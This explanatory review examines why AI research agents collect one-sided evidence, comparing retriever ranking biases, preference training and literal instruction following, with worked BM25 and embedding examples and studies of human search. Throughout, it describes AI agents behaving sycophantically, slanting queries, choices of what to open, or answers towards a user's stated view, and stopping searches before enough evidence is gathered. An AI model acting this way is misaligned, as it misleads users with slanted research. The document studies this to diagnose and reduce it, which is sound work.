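# Why AI research agents gather one-sided evidence: retrieval, preference training or literal instruction following

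## One-sided evidence gathering and its proposed causes

A search agent is a language model that can use a search engine. It writes its own queries, chooses which results to open, decides when to stop and then writes an answer with citations. Companies offer such agents to the public under names like "deep research". Researchers who audit them have found that the answers often lean to one side of a question, commonly the side that the user's wording suggested. Gathering evidence mainly for one side is called confirmatory search, and it is closely related to the confirmation bias that psychologists describe in people.

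In an invented example, a user writes, "I think melatonin harms sleep. Can you look into it?" Melatonin is a hormone that many people take to help them fall asleep. The agent runs a few searches, opens five studies and returns a report in which four of the five find harm. Even if every citation is accurate, the report may be one-sided, depending on what the studies the agent didn't open found.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures one-sidedness by comparing the documents an agent opens with a pool fixed in advance. Each document gets a score between −1 and 1 for the side it supports and how strongly. The average over the pool represents what the available evidence supports, and the average over the opened documents represents what the agent saw. Suppose the pool holds 20 melatonin studies, of which 8 find harm (score 1) and 12 find benefit (score −1), so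 the pool average is −0.2. If the agent opens five studies, four finding harm and one finding benefit, their average is +0.6, so the agent's evidence favors harm while the pool favors benefit. If 16 of the 20 studies had found harm, the pool average would also be +0.6, and the same five studies would be a fair sample. The measure depends on the chosen pool, and a pool of bad studies gives an unreliable average.

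Deployed research agents often give one-sided answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked public systems 168 debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. In August 2025, the rate for deep research agents ranged from 54.7% (GPT-5) to 94.8% (Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode). The test is lenient, since a single opposing statement in a long report is enough to pass. It covers only the finished answer, and the slant could have arisen at any of several earlier steps.

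### The search loop

The melatonin search starts from a user message that already names a direction, "harms". The agent could search for "melatonin sleep quality trial", or it could reuse the user's wording and search for "melatonin harms sleep". Reusing words this way, whether from the user's message or from the agent's own guess, is called query echo.

The retriever, the part of the search engine that ranks documents, then scores the collection against the query, and the top few results surface, meaning that they appear with a title and a snippet each. The agent opens only some of them, and it may pick the titles that fit the claim. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, log surfacing and opening separately because an opposing study that never appeared in the results calls for a different remedy from one that appeared but was not opened. After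 each document, the agent either searches again or stops. Once it stops, it writes the answer, where it can still give one side more weight than the documents it read warrant.

This process is a loop because everything the agent has read feeds into its next query. A first study about morning grogginess prompts a search for "melatonin next-day grogginess", which brings up more evidence of grogginess. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect by running a public agent called Open Deep Research in pairs on 36 debate tasks. Both runs in a pair had access to the same documents and began with the same query, but one run ranked the supporting documents first and the other ranked the opposing documents first. By the fourth search, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75.0% had opened a different sequence of documents. After only two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed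 by 0.58 between the two rankings, on a scale with a range of 2. The user's message was the same throughout, so neither an opinion nor a request can explain the gap. The rankings were deliberately extreme, though, and on questions from medical reviews, with two smaller models, the corresponding gap was 0.24.

Agents can also commit too early to one line of search on factual questions. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled failed searches by the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures came from the exploration stage, before the agent had a reliable direction. On GAIA, a benchmark of more general assistant tasks, the share was about 6%. BrowseComp agents that pursued concrete candidates but seldom switched between them succeeded only 25% of the time. These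 factual puzzles have no "for" and "against", so the results are evidence about early commitment in general. However, an agent that tends to stay with its first direction will tend to stay with the user's if it starts there.

Some agents stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a result from the SeekBench benchmark, in which 76.5% of runs by agents trained with reinforcement learning ended in an answer before the agent had enough evidence for it. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes the same habit in shopping agents, which in failed runs often settled for an acceptable product after looking at only a few visible options. Stopping there is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample, and risky if someone else controls their order. But early stopping may not add a slant of its own. When Xiao and colleagues repeated each medical search three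 times, the effect of the agent's document choices on a given question was fairly consistent between runs (a correlation of about 0.68), while the effect of its stopping decisions was close to noise (about 0.10).

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Some of the proposed causes lie in the model's training, which usually has four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It can then continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to help. Given the melatonin message, it might produce a second forum post complaining about sleeping pills. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and it learns to treat a message as an instruction to carry out.

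Next comes preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same message, developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score higher. Finally, in reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts problems whose outcome a program can check, such as finding the known answer to a question with a search tool. Training strengthens whatever steps led to success. This reward gives no credit for opening a study with opposing evidence, which might be one reason agents learn to stop early.

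Developers mix these stages, and an automated judge with a written rubric often replaces the human rater. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the wording of such rubrics has a small effect. A small model trained against rubrics that stressed values like supportiveness wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than one trained against rubrics that played those values down. So if a finished assistant agrees too readily, that is not enough evidence that human raters are the cause.

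### Three causes and their predictions

One proposed cause lies in the retriever and requires no fault in the model. On this account, the retriever favours documents that repeat the query's words, so a query containing "harms" brings up documents that mostly argue for harm. Stafford's *Confirmation bias in search* gives the example of the query "health benefits of coriander", which overlaps more with pages that contain "health benefits" than with pages that don't. Stafford adds that engines that now handle synonyms may return more balanced results. In his own test, Google's answer was that Sheffield was the most dangerous major city in its county when he asked if it was unsafe, and one of the safest in the UK when he asked if it was safe, but some people who repeated the test found no such difference. This explanation covers only the ranking step. It predicts that the same query brings up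 the same slant whoever types it, and that the slant disappears with an engine that ignores which side a query takes.

The second proposed cause, preference training, would act through the agent's own choices. If raters like answers that agree with them, training may teach the model to agree. An agent with that habit could write queries that favor the user's view, open studies that seem to support it, stop searching once it has support, or simply slant the final answer. If this is the cause, the evidence should favor whichever view the user states. Changing "I think melatonin harms sleep" to "I think melatonin helps sleep", with everything else fixed, should reverse which side the evidence favors. The change should have less effect on a version of the model from before preference training.

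The resulting behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it as inappropriate agreement, so endorsing a valid claim does not count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of sound reasoning or due correction. The melatonin message contains a cue. Showing a shift would require knowing what the agent collects for a user with no opinion, and showing a loss would require knowing that the wider literature does not itself lean towards harm. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that flattery is a separate behaviour. Praise for the user's question would not steer a search.

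Authors sometimes use "sycophancy" more broadly. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the term also covers retrieval systems that surface information matching the perspective in the query, a behavior that comes from the retriever. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on an older description of sycophants as people who want to "satisfy the letter of your instructions", which is close to the remaining proposed cause, literal instruction following. A report of "sycophancy" in a search agent may therefore describe the effect of any of the three causes.

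Literal instruction following means doing what the words of the request ask, without inferring that the user wants a balanced answer. "Look into it" could mean "find out whether it is true" or "find me material on this". An agent that takes the second, narrower reading searches for evidence that melatonin harms sleep, because that is what the message mentions. Developers have trained some models in this direction. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, that family follows instructions "more literally" than its predecessors, which inferred intent more freely. Anthropic warned users of its Claude 4 models that they might have to ask explicitly for anything beyond the request, and describes the later Claude Opus 4.8 as interpreting prompts "literally and explicitly". Not all models behave this way. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's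 intent is unclear. These remarks are about prompts in general, so they show that some models tend to read requests literally, but not that this makes their searches one-sided.

If literal instruction following is the cause, the evidence should lean in the direction the request specifies, regardless of the user's opinion. A user who believes melatonin helps but asks for studies of harm should get studies of harm. The original message cannot test this because "it" in the request refers back to the opinion, so changing the opinion also changes the request. The predictions below assume a message that separates the two, such as "I think melatonin harms sleep. Find studies on melatonin and sleep."

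| Proposed cause | Where it acts | The user states the opposite opinion | The request asks for both sides | The engine ignores the query's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever favours the query's wording | Ranking | No change, if the query stays the same | Balance improves only if the queries change | The slant disappears |
| Preference training rewards agreement | Query, opening, stopping, answer | The slant reverses | The slant shrinks, and some lean towards the user may remain | Slanted queries lose their effect; slanted opening and answering remain |
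| The agent follows the request literally | Query, opening, stopping | No change | The slant disappears | Search results become balanced, but the agent may still pass over studies outside the request |

### How the causes combine

The table treats each cause as if it worked alone, but in practice they can depend on each other. A slanted query changes what the agent finds only if the search engine responds to the slant. If "melatonin harms sleep" and "melatonin improves sleep" return the same ten studies, the choice of query has no effect at this step. A neutral query such as "melatonin sleep trial" also avoids the slant, even if the engine responds strongly to stance. Fixing either the query or the engine would remove all the slant from the results, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage share of it. Slant can still enter when the agent chooses which studies to open and when to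 stop, since an agent with a perfectly balanced page of results can still open only the studies of harm.

In Xiao and Yu's data, one model tended to repeat a wrong answer from the prompt in its queries, and their keyword engine ranked documents by those same words. They therefore could not tell whether the model preferred the user's answer or was only repeating words from the prompt. Repeating them need not reveal a preference, because the user's words are often decent search terms.

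The clearest example in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues has the same problem. When asked "why should we ban bottled water?", GPT-5's deep research mode returned mostly arguments for a ban, and when asked "why should we not ban bottled water?", it returned mostly arguments against one. The researchers call this sycophantic, but each question asks for reasons on one side, and neither states what the user believes. An agent that answered each question literally would return the same two reports, and a search engine that matched the wording of each question would push in the same direction.

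Two rival explanations also fit one-sided search. The agent may treat the user's opinion as evidence, since a person who has slept badly on melatonin does know something about its effects. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that moves towards a stated view may be updating rationally. Alternatively, the agent may be testing its own guess by looking for cases where the guess predicts a yes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this fault in how models select evidence, which could slant a search even when the user has expressed no opinion.

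## How search engines rank documents that repeat the query's words

The retriever is the easiest of the proposed causes to test by itself. A researcher can keep the query fixed, change only the documents, and see which rank higher. No user expresses an opinion and no agent chooses what to search for, so neither preference training nor literal instruction following can explain the result. Such experiments support part of the retriever explanation. Retrievers respond strongly to a document's wording and only weakly to the side it takes, so the effect of a slanted query depends on how differently the two sides write.

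### Keyword ranking

Keyword ranking gives a document credit for every query word it contains. The usual method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that many search systems still use. For a query Q, the score of a document D is a sum with one term for each query word t:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / [f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length)]

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

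In the first line, f(t) is the number of times the word appears in the document. In the second, N is the number of documents in the collection and n(t) is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is therefore larger for rarer words. The constants k and b are settings, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a second occurrence of a word in a document of average length raises its contribution by 37.5%, and further repeats add less and less. A single occurrence in a document twice that length contributes about 71% as much as it would in one of average length.

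Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents of equal length, and no query word occurs more than once in any of them. The long fraction then equals 1, and a document's score is the sum of the IDFs of the query words it contains. If "melatonin" appears in 20 documents, "harms" in 50 and "sleep" in 100, their IDFs are about 3.89, 2.99 and 2.30. Each row below represents a document whose main claim is the sentence shown.

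| Document's main claim | Score for "melatonin harms sleep" | Score for "melatonin sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Melatonin harms sleep | 9.17 | 6.19 |
| Melatonin is safe for sleep | 6.19 | 6.19 |
| Melatonin does not harm sleep | 9.17 with stemming, 6.19 without | 6.19 |

The first two rows show the effect proposed in the retriever explanation. The document that argues for harm ranks higher when the query includes the user's word "harms", and the two documents tie when the query is neutral.

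The third row shows a limit of matching words. Many engines apply stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "harms" and "harm" count as the same word. The example assumes that the 50 documents already include both forms. After stemming, the document that denies any harm contains all the query words and also scores 9.17. Its "not" doesn't affect its score because the query doesn't contain that word. Adding "not" to the query would hardly help. If 900 of the 1,000 documents contain it, its IDF is about 0.11, and many engines drop such common words.

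BM25 scores documents on the query words they contain, so it gives one-sided results only where the two sides use different words. Suppose 8 of the 20 melatonin documents argue for harm and 12 for benefit. If the 12 say "improves sleep", the query "melatonin harms sleep" ranks the 8 harm documents first, and an agent that reads the top five results sees only arguments for harm. If the 12 say "does not harm sleep", all 20 tie at 9.17, and their order depends on something unrelated to the claim.

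Opposing sides use different words on some real topics and mostly the same words on others. American opponents of the estate tax often call it the "death tax", so a search for that phrase will bring up mostly their pages. Pages that blame vaccines for autism and pages that refute the idea share nearly all their important words, so a keyword engine has little basis for distinguishing them.

### Embedding retrievers

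An embedding retriever can match a document that shares no words with the query. A neural network called an encoder turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers that is 768 long in many common models. An encoder has already done the same for every document. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or their dot product:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (|q| × |d|)

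Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "insomnia" and "trouble sleeping" end up close together.

The encoder learns this from examples. Each one pairs a query with a relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, and training raises the query's similarity to the relevant passage relative to the others. In a common version, the model divides each similarity by a small constant such as 0.01, takes the exponential, and computes the relevant passage's share of the total. If the relevant passage has a similarity of 0.80 and a single irrelevant one has 0.79, that share is 73%; if the irrelevant one has 0.75, it is over 99%. This objective doesn't depend on which side a passage takes unless the developers deliberately put opposing passages among the irrelevant ones.

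A simplified example shows how a document's stance can have little effect on its ranking. Suppose, unrealistically, that a vector had three numbers, one for melatonin, one for sleep, and one that is positive for harm and negative for benefit. The query "melatonin harms sleep" might be (0.7, 0.7, 0.1). A document that argues for harm has the same vector, so its cosine with the query is 1.00. A document that argues for benefit is (0.7, 0.7, −0.1) and scores 0.98, while one on melatonin and skin care is (0.7, 0, 0.1) and scores only 0.71. The scores differ much more by topic than by stance. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, suspect that this happens in real retrievers, because one or two words usually carry the perspective of a query and the rest of its meaning overshadows them.

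### Literal bias and other surface biases

Embedding retrievers, also called dense retrievers, can match meanings, but they still reward exact words. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues took facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia passages and turned each into a question, such as "When was Seyhun born?" For each question, they built two versions of the document that answers it, differing in one surface feature. To measure literal bias, they called the man "Seyhun" in one version and "Houshang Seyhoun" in the other. Both versions give his date of birth.

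For each of 250 questions, the researchers subtracted one document's score from the other's. They divided the average gap by its standard error to get a t-statistic, which is statistically significant beyond about 1.97. The document that used the same form of the name as the query scored higher on average, with a t of 14.37 for one retriever (a version of Contriever) and 16.62 for another (Dragon+). With 250 pairs, a t of 16 means the average gap is about as large as the standard deviation of the gaps, which is a large effect.

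The same method revealed three more biases. Position bias favors a document that gives the answer in its first sentence over one that gives it later. Brevity bias favors the answering sentence alone over the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. Repetition bias favors documents that mention the subject of the question several times. These features often affected the score more than the presence of the answer did.

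The researchers then combined the biases so that they all worked against the document with the answer. One document repeated the subject's name but never answered the question, while the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. The pairs are deliberately extreme, and few real pages surround an answer with sentences from a different article.

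These questions have factual answers and no opposing sides, so the experiments don't measure stance. They extend the retriever explanation beyond BM25, since an embedding retriever that favors documents with matching names may well also favor documents that repeat a query word like "harms". The other biases could slant results even when the query is neutral. If the case for harm mostly appears in short posts that open with their conclusion, and the case against it in long trial reports that end with theirs, position and brevity bias would both favor the case for harm. Whether the sides of a real dispute differ in this way depends on the topic.

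### Rewriting the query

Agents write their own queries, and many search systems also rewrite the queries they receive. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting removes the four biases, using six retrievers and the document pairs from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. With the original queries, the average absolute t-statistic across the 24 combinations of retriever and bias was 8.72. After a language model rephrased the queries, the average fell 54% to 4.02, and the number of combinations with a significant bias fell from 21 to 13.

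Part of that improvement is misleading, because a t-statistic falls when the average gap between paired documents shrinks or when the gaps vary more. Suppose the average gap over 200 pairs is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a t of about 7.1. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation and leaves the average at 0.10, t drops to about 3.5, although the retriever's average bias is unchanged.

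Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly the retrievers' scores correlated with each feature. They compared simply rephrasing the query with two methods in which a language model first invents a passage that might answer it. HyDE searches with the invented passage instead of the query, and Query2Doc adds the passage to the query.

| Bias | Correlation with the original query | Simple rephrasing | HyDE | Query2Doc |
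|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.36 | down 10% | down 56% | down 48% |
| Literal match | 0.43 | up 7% | down 20% | down 36% |
| Position | 0.11 | up 373% | up 2% | up 55% |
| Repetition | 0.21 | up 112% | up 59% | up 13% |

Simple rephrasing made the scores more sensitive to three of the four features, so it hid those biases by making the scores noisier. It also did little when the biases were combined. On the test that sets a biased document against the true answer, accuracy after rephrasing was between 0% and 3.6% for the three retrievers reported. HyDE raised it to 20% for one of them and to 4% or less for the other two.

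An agent is therefore unlikely to cure these biases just by rephrasing the user's message. The effect on stance depends on which words survive, since BM25 gives credit for "harms" only if the rewrite keeps it. HyDE has a further weakness on contested questions, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test any. The passage it invents has to give some answer, and if it says that melatonin disrupts sleep, the retriever will look for documents that resemble that passage.

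### Documents that make the opposite claim

To separate wording from stance, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, reversed individual claims in documents. They used 284 topics, each with a list of claims that a full answer should cover and documents that support them. A language model wrote the opposite of each claim, then rewrote only the part of the document that supported the original. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. This produced about 63,000 pairs of original and rewritten documents.

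Two embedding retrievers did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original document higher in 56.0% of pairs, and a model from Jina did so in 52.2%. BM25 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 83.9% of pairs where the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

BM25 is the simplest method, yet it separates the versions better than the others do. The 84% is best read as sensitivity to wording, because the BM25 formula contains nothing that represents a claim. A document's score changes only if an edit adds or removes a query word or changes the document's length, and a tiny difference in score is enough to decide which version ranks higher. Inserting a single "not" makes a document slightly longer and so slightly lowers its score, whatever the sentence now means.

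The documents in some pairs may also still partly agree, although they were meant to be opposites, and this could push the embedding retrievers towards a tie. Two people checked a sample of 120. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%.

Earlier work had found similar failures. *NevIR* (2023) reports that first-stage retrievers, the fast ones that search a whole collection, return documents with similar words regardless of negation. It recommends including negation in the training data and adding a second stage, in which a slower model processes the query and each document together, but warns that the second stage is not sufficient on its own. *BoolQuestions* (2024) tested queries that contain a negation. Stronger embedding retrievers found more of the relevant passages but also returned many that the negation should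 have excluded, even when the retrievers were built from large language models.

This weakness reduces the effect of a slanted query, but it also means that a search agent looking for counter-evidence may get almost the same documents back if it only adds "not" to its query. The agent would probably do better to use words that the other side uses, such as "melatonin improves sleep quality".

### Documents from opposing sides

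In real collections, the stance of a query does change the results, because different people write the two sides and tend to choose different arguments and words. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 contentious questions from debate sites and surveys, with an average of 2.3 perspectives on each. In one experiment they replaced the question with a statement for one side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and then with its opposite. They measured the lean as (p − n) / p, where p and n are the percentages of returned documents containing the supporting and the opposing view, so 40% and 30% would give a lean of 0.25. On Wikipedia, each statement shifted the lean towards its own side in every retriever they tried.

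Chen and Choi call this retriever sycophancy, although the retriever receives no information about the user.

This result differs from the near-ties in *Coverage Under Contradiction* because the documents differ. In that paper, the two versions shared almost every word, and the embedding retrievers scored them about equally. In Chen and Choi's collections, a page critical of ChatGPT probably mentions cheating and misinformation, while a favorable page probably mentions tutoring and productivity. A query that mentions harm is therefore closer in meaning to the critical page. Together, the experiments suggest that embedding retrievers respond mainly to the topics that usually accompany a position, and only weakly to the position itself.

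The collection usually contained documents for every perspective, so it was not the main obstacle. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results of several retrievers on a large snapshot of the web, the pool covered every perspective for about 89% of questions. The best single retriever, limited to five results, did so for about 40%, though the pool had the advantage of being much larger. Asking GPT-4 to write several perspectives on the question and then searching for each one improved coverage in six of eight settings.

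Chen and Choi also found that retrievers favored supporting documents when the query was the original question. When the top five results missed one side, it was usually the opposing one. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency in a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing claims. Even without an instruction to find one side, between 55.5% and 66.1% of the relevant results supported the claim.

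The paper calls these queries neutral, but each one states the claim, as in "It should be allowed to have military recruitment in schools." Part of the lean may therefore be ordinary matching between an affirmative query and affirmative documents. The paper's news collection is a cleaner case because the query names only a topic, such as terrorism, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets contribute equally. In five of the six retrievers, right-wing articles made up 37.6% to 44.3% of the relevant results, against an even share of 33.3%. BM25 had the highest share, 44.3%. It has no learned associations with politics, so its lean must come from how the outlets write, perhaps from how often they repeat the topic word or how long their articles are.

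Zhao and colleagues treat the retriever's weak response to stance as a defect. They adjusted the query and document vectors to give the requested perspective more weight, and essays based on the results matched that perspective more closely. This helps a user who asks for articles against a proposal. But if an agent's queries already favor one side, the same change would probably make its evidence more one-sided, because the search results would reflect that slant more strongly.

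### Search-by-answer bias

Embedding retrievers may also favor one side when the query is neutral and both sides write in the same way, because developers usually build them from language models that have already learned a great deal about the world. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, asked whether that knowledge affects ranking. For the query "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", where the expected answer is India, they wrote two passages that differ in one word, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both passages address the question, so a retriever that ranks by topic alone should score them about equally.

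Before any retrieval, they measured how strongly the model behind the retriever expects each answer. They gave it the start of the sentence, "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and calculated

x = ln p(expected answer) − ln p(alternative answer)

If the model gives India a probability of 60% and Bulgaria 2%, x is about 3.4. The paper then tested whether a larger x went with a larger advantage for the passage that names the expected answer.

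The model's expectation correlated positively with the advantage in all eight retrievers, each tested on 1,000 examples. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an older retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Squared, they mean that the expectation accounts for about 4% to 27% of the variation in the advantage. The passage with the expected answer scored higher in 62.5% of examples for DPR and 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, where 50% would mean no bias toward either passage.

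A harder test paired a passage that gave an unexpected answer to the question with one that contained the expected answer but didn't address the question. For a question about Roy's citizenship, one passage said that he has citizenship in Bulgaria, and the other that he died in India. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the second kind of passage higher in 65.0% of examples, and the least affected retriever did so in 36.6%.

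In these tests the expected answer was usually true, so favouring it could be useful. Avigad and colleagues therefore tested questions with several correct answers, using a natural collection of documents. All the retrievers ranked evidence for the answer their model already knew above evidence for equally correct answers it didn't know. This finding is more worrying as a source of one-sided research, because contested questions also have more than one answer worth reading about.

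The retriever could therefore lean towards one answer even when the agent writes a neutral query. If its language model rates "improves sleep" as the most likely continuation of a sentence about melatonin, then "What does melatonin do to sleep?" could bring up studies of benefit first. This would happen for every user, and if a user had said that melatonin is harmful, it would partly offset a query slanted towards harm. Making the engine ignore the query's stance would therefore not guarantee balanced results. This reasoning extrapolates from the experiments, which tested facts with short answers, such as countries, and not arguments.

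The size of the effect in ordinary documents is uncertain. Qwen3-Embedding-8B favored the expected answer in 94.6% of Avigad and colleagues' sentence pairs, but favored the original document in only 56.0% of the pairs in Abrishamchian and colleagues' *Coverage Under Contradiction*. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Avigad and colleagues used single sentences in which little but the answer varied, while editing a claim in a long document changes its vector much less. They also kept only examples in which the model already favored the expected answer, whereas Abrishamchian and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the models would find the original claims more familiar.

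### Adding the agent's reasoning to the query

The retrievers described so far receive only a query, but research agents usually write out some reasoning before each search. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the retriever that reasoning as well. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a musician searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". The query alone returns pages about video game studios. In the reasoning just before the search, the agent writes that it wants a composer, that earlier searches identified a prize as the Grammy, and that the style is probably progressive house. AgentIR turns the reasoning and the query into a single vector, and the search then returns pages on the right topic.

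The system is Qwen3-Embedding-4B trained further on 5,238 searches by a research agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark derived from BrowseComp, the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 48.7% of questions correctly with the original embedding model, 55.5% with the reasoning added but no further training, 59.4% with the training alone, and 66.3% with both. The reasoning alone helped less with another agent, GLM-4.7, whose accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 50.9%.

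Some of the benefit comes from guesses. The agent had not confirmed that the style was progressive house, but it guessed correctly, which narrowed the search. Wrong guesses make the search worse. When Chen and colleagues also included the reasoning from earlier turns, accuracy did not improve, and the extra text contained more incorrect claims than correct ones. The current reasoning alone worked best, apparently because the agent had by then dropped failed candidates and kept only what it had confirmed.

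This design suggests that AgentIR would reinforce an agent's existing view, though the benchmark doesn't test this because it contains only questions with one right answer. If an agent writes, "Melatonin probably harms sleep by causing grogginess, so I should look for trials", and then issues the neutral query "melatonin sleep trial", an ordinary retriever receives only the query, which doesn't mention harm. AgentIR also receives the reasoning, so "harms" and "grogginess" affect the ranking even though the query is neutral. The results would then support the agent's view, which would appear again in its next piece of reasoning.

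The filtering that helps on puzzles might not help on contested questions. A wrong candidate for a musician soon conflicts with a clue, such as the year of a prize, so the agent abandons it. The view that melatonin harms sleep is unlikely to be ruled out so clearly, because some studies support it. In AgentIR's training, a language model that knew the true answer chose which document to reward at each step, so AgentIR may have learned to discount some wrong guesses. Contested questions have no agreed answer to guide such training.

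## People searching with Google and chatbots

People who type their own queries into Google have had no preference training and aren't carrying out someone else's request. If their queries still lean towards what they already believe, one-sided queries can arise without either of those causes. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, covering Google, ChatGPT, the AI-powered Bing and custom-built search tools. Leung and Urminsky registered their plans for 14 of the studies before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. They found that people word their searches to fit their beliefs, the tools return results that fit the wording, and the beliefs change less than they would after a broader search. They call this the narrow search effect.

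### Beliefs and search terms

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, and then wrote the term they would use to search Google. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term on a seven-point scale. Most terms were neutral, and 9% to 34% leaned one way or the other, depending on the topic. The direction of the term correlated with the person's belief at 0.13 to 0.24, so belief accounted for at most 6% of the variation in direction.

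The correlation was stronger, 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and without that 8% the correlation was still 0.31. Most people therefore seem to slant their searches without meaning to, although they may not know or admit why they chose their words.

To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, the researchers randomly gave 1,658 people one of two opposed search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their opinion after the search. In a similar study, 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to one of the opposed terms. The table gives the difference in beliefs between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

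| Topic | Terms leaning to one side | Correlation of term with prior belief | Effect of the assigned term, Google (d) | Effect of the assigned term, ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
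| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | no data |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | no data |

The caffeine figure for ChatGPT doesn't fit its reported significance level, because an effect of 0.1 among about 190 people could easily arise by chance. The other ChatGPT effects are medium-sized, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. For example, an answer about the benefits of caffeine also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

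The wording of the search term had no detectable effect by itself. When 251 people saw the same balanced results under three different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ significantly (p = 0.52). But the results did affect a small real decision. In another experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

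These experiments gave everyone a slanted term, while most people choose a neutral one, so the effect in ordinary use should be smaller. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 751 people, who rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. One group searched with their own terms, and each extra point of belief before the search went with 0.64 extra points afterwards. The other group had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", and the figure fell to 0.55, a modest but statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). The direction of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so most of the persistence of belief had other causes.

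### Attempts to reduce the effect

Asking people to search again did not help. Of 130 people who searched for information on caffeine, half ran a second search. Among those who searched twice, beliefs before and after searching correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.58 among those who searched once. The sample is too small to show that the second search made things worse, but there is no sign that people noticed and corrected for the slant in the first results.

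Asking people to reflect worked better, but it removed only about half of the gap in beliefs. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Without a prompt, the two groups' beliefs ended up 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. When people first considered how searching for the opposite term might have changed their beliefs, the gap was 0.87 points. In *MetaCues* (2026), a later test of prompts, 146 people searched with an AI tool, and cues to think critically had no significant effect on how many queries they wrote or how many sources they clicked. The cues could still have made the queries more balanced, since those counts would not show this.

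Leung and Urminsky then changed what the search tool returned instead of intervening with its users. They built a search engine that let 333 people type any query about caffeine but showed some of them results for a different query. Beliefs about caffeine were most positive among people who saw results for "caffeine health benefits", less positive among those who saw results for both risks and benefits, and most negative among those who saw results for risks or for their own query. Participants rated the balanced results as no less useful or relevant than the results for their own query.

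Milder changes also shifted beliefs. When half of the ten results came from a balanced query and half from the user's own, the average belief about caffeine rose from 4.22 to 4.72. In a chatbot study, 793 people asked ChatGPT how age affects mental abilities. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. The average belief was 3.40 with the first version and 3.98 with the second.

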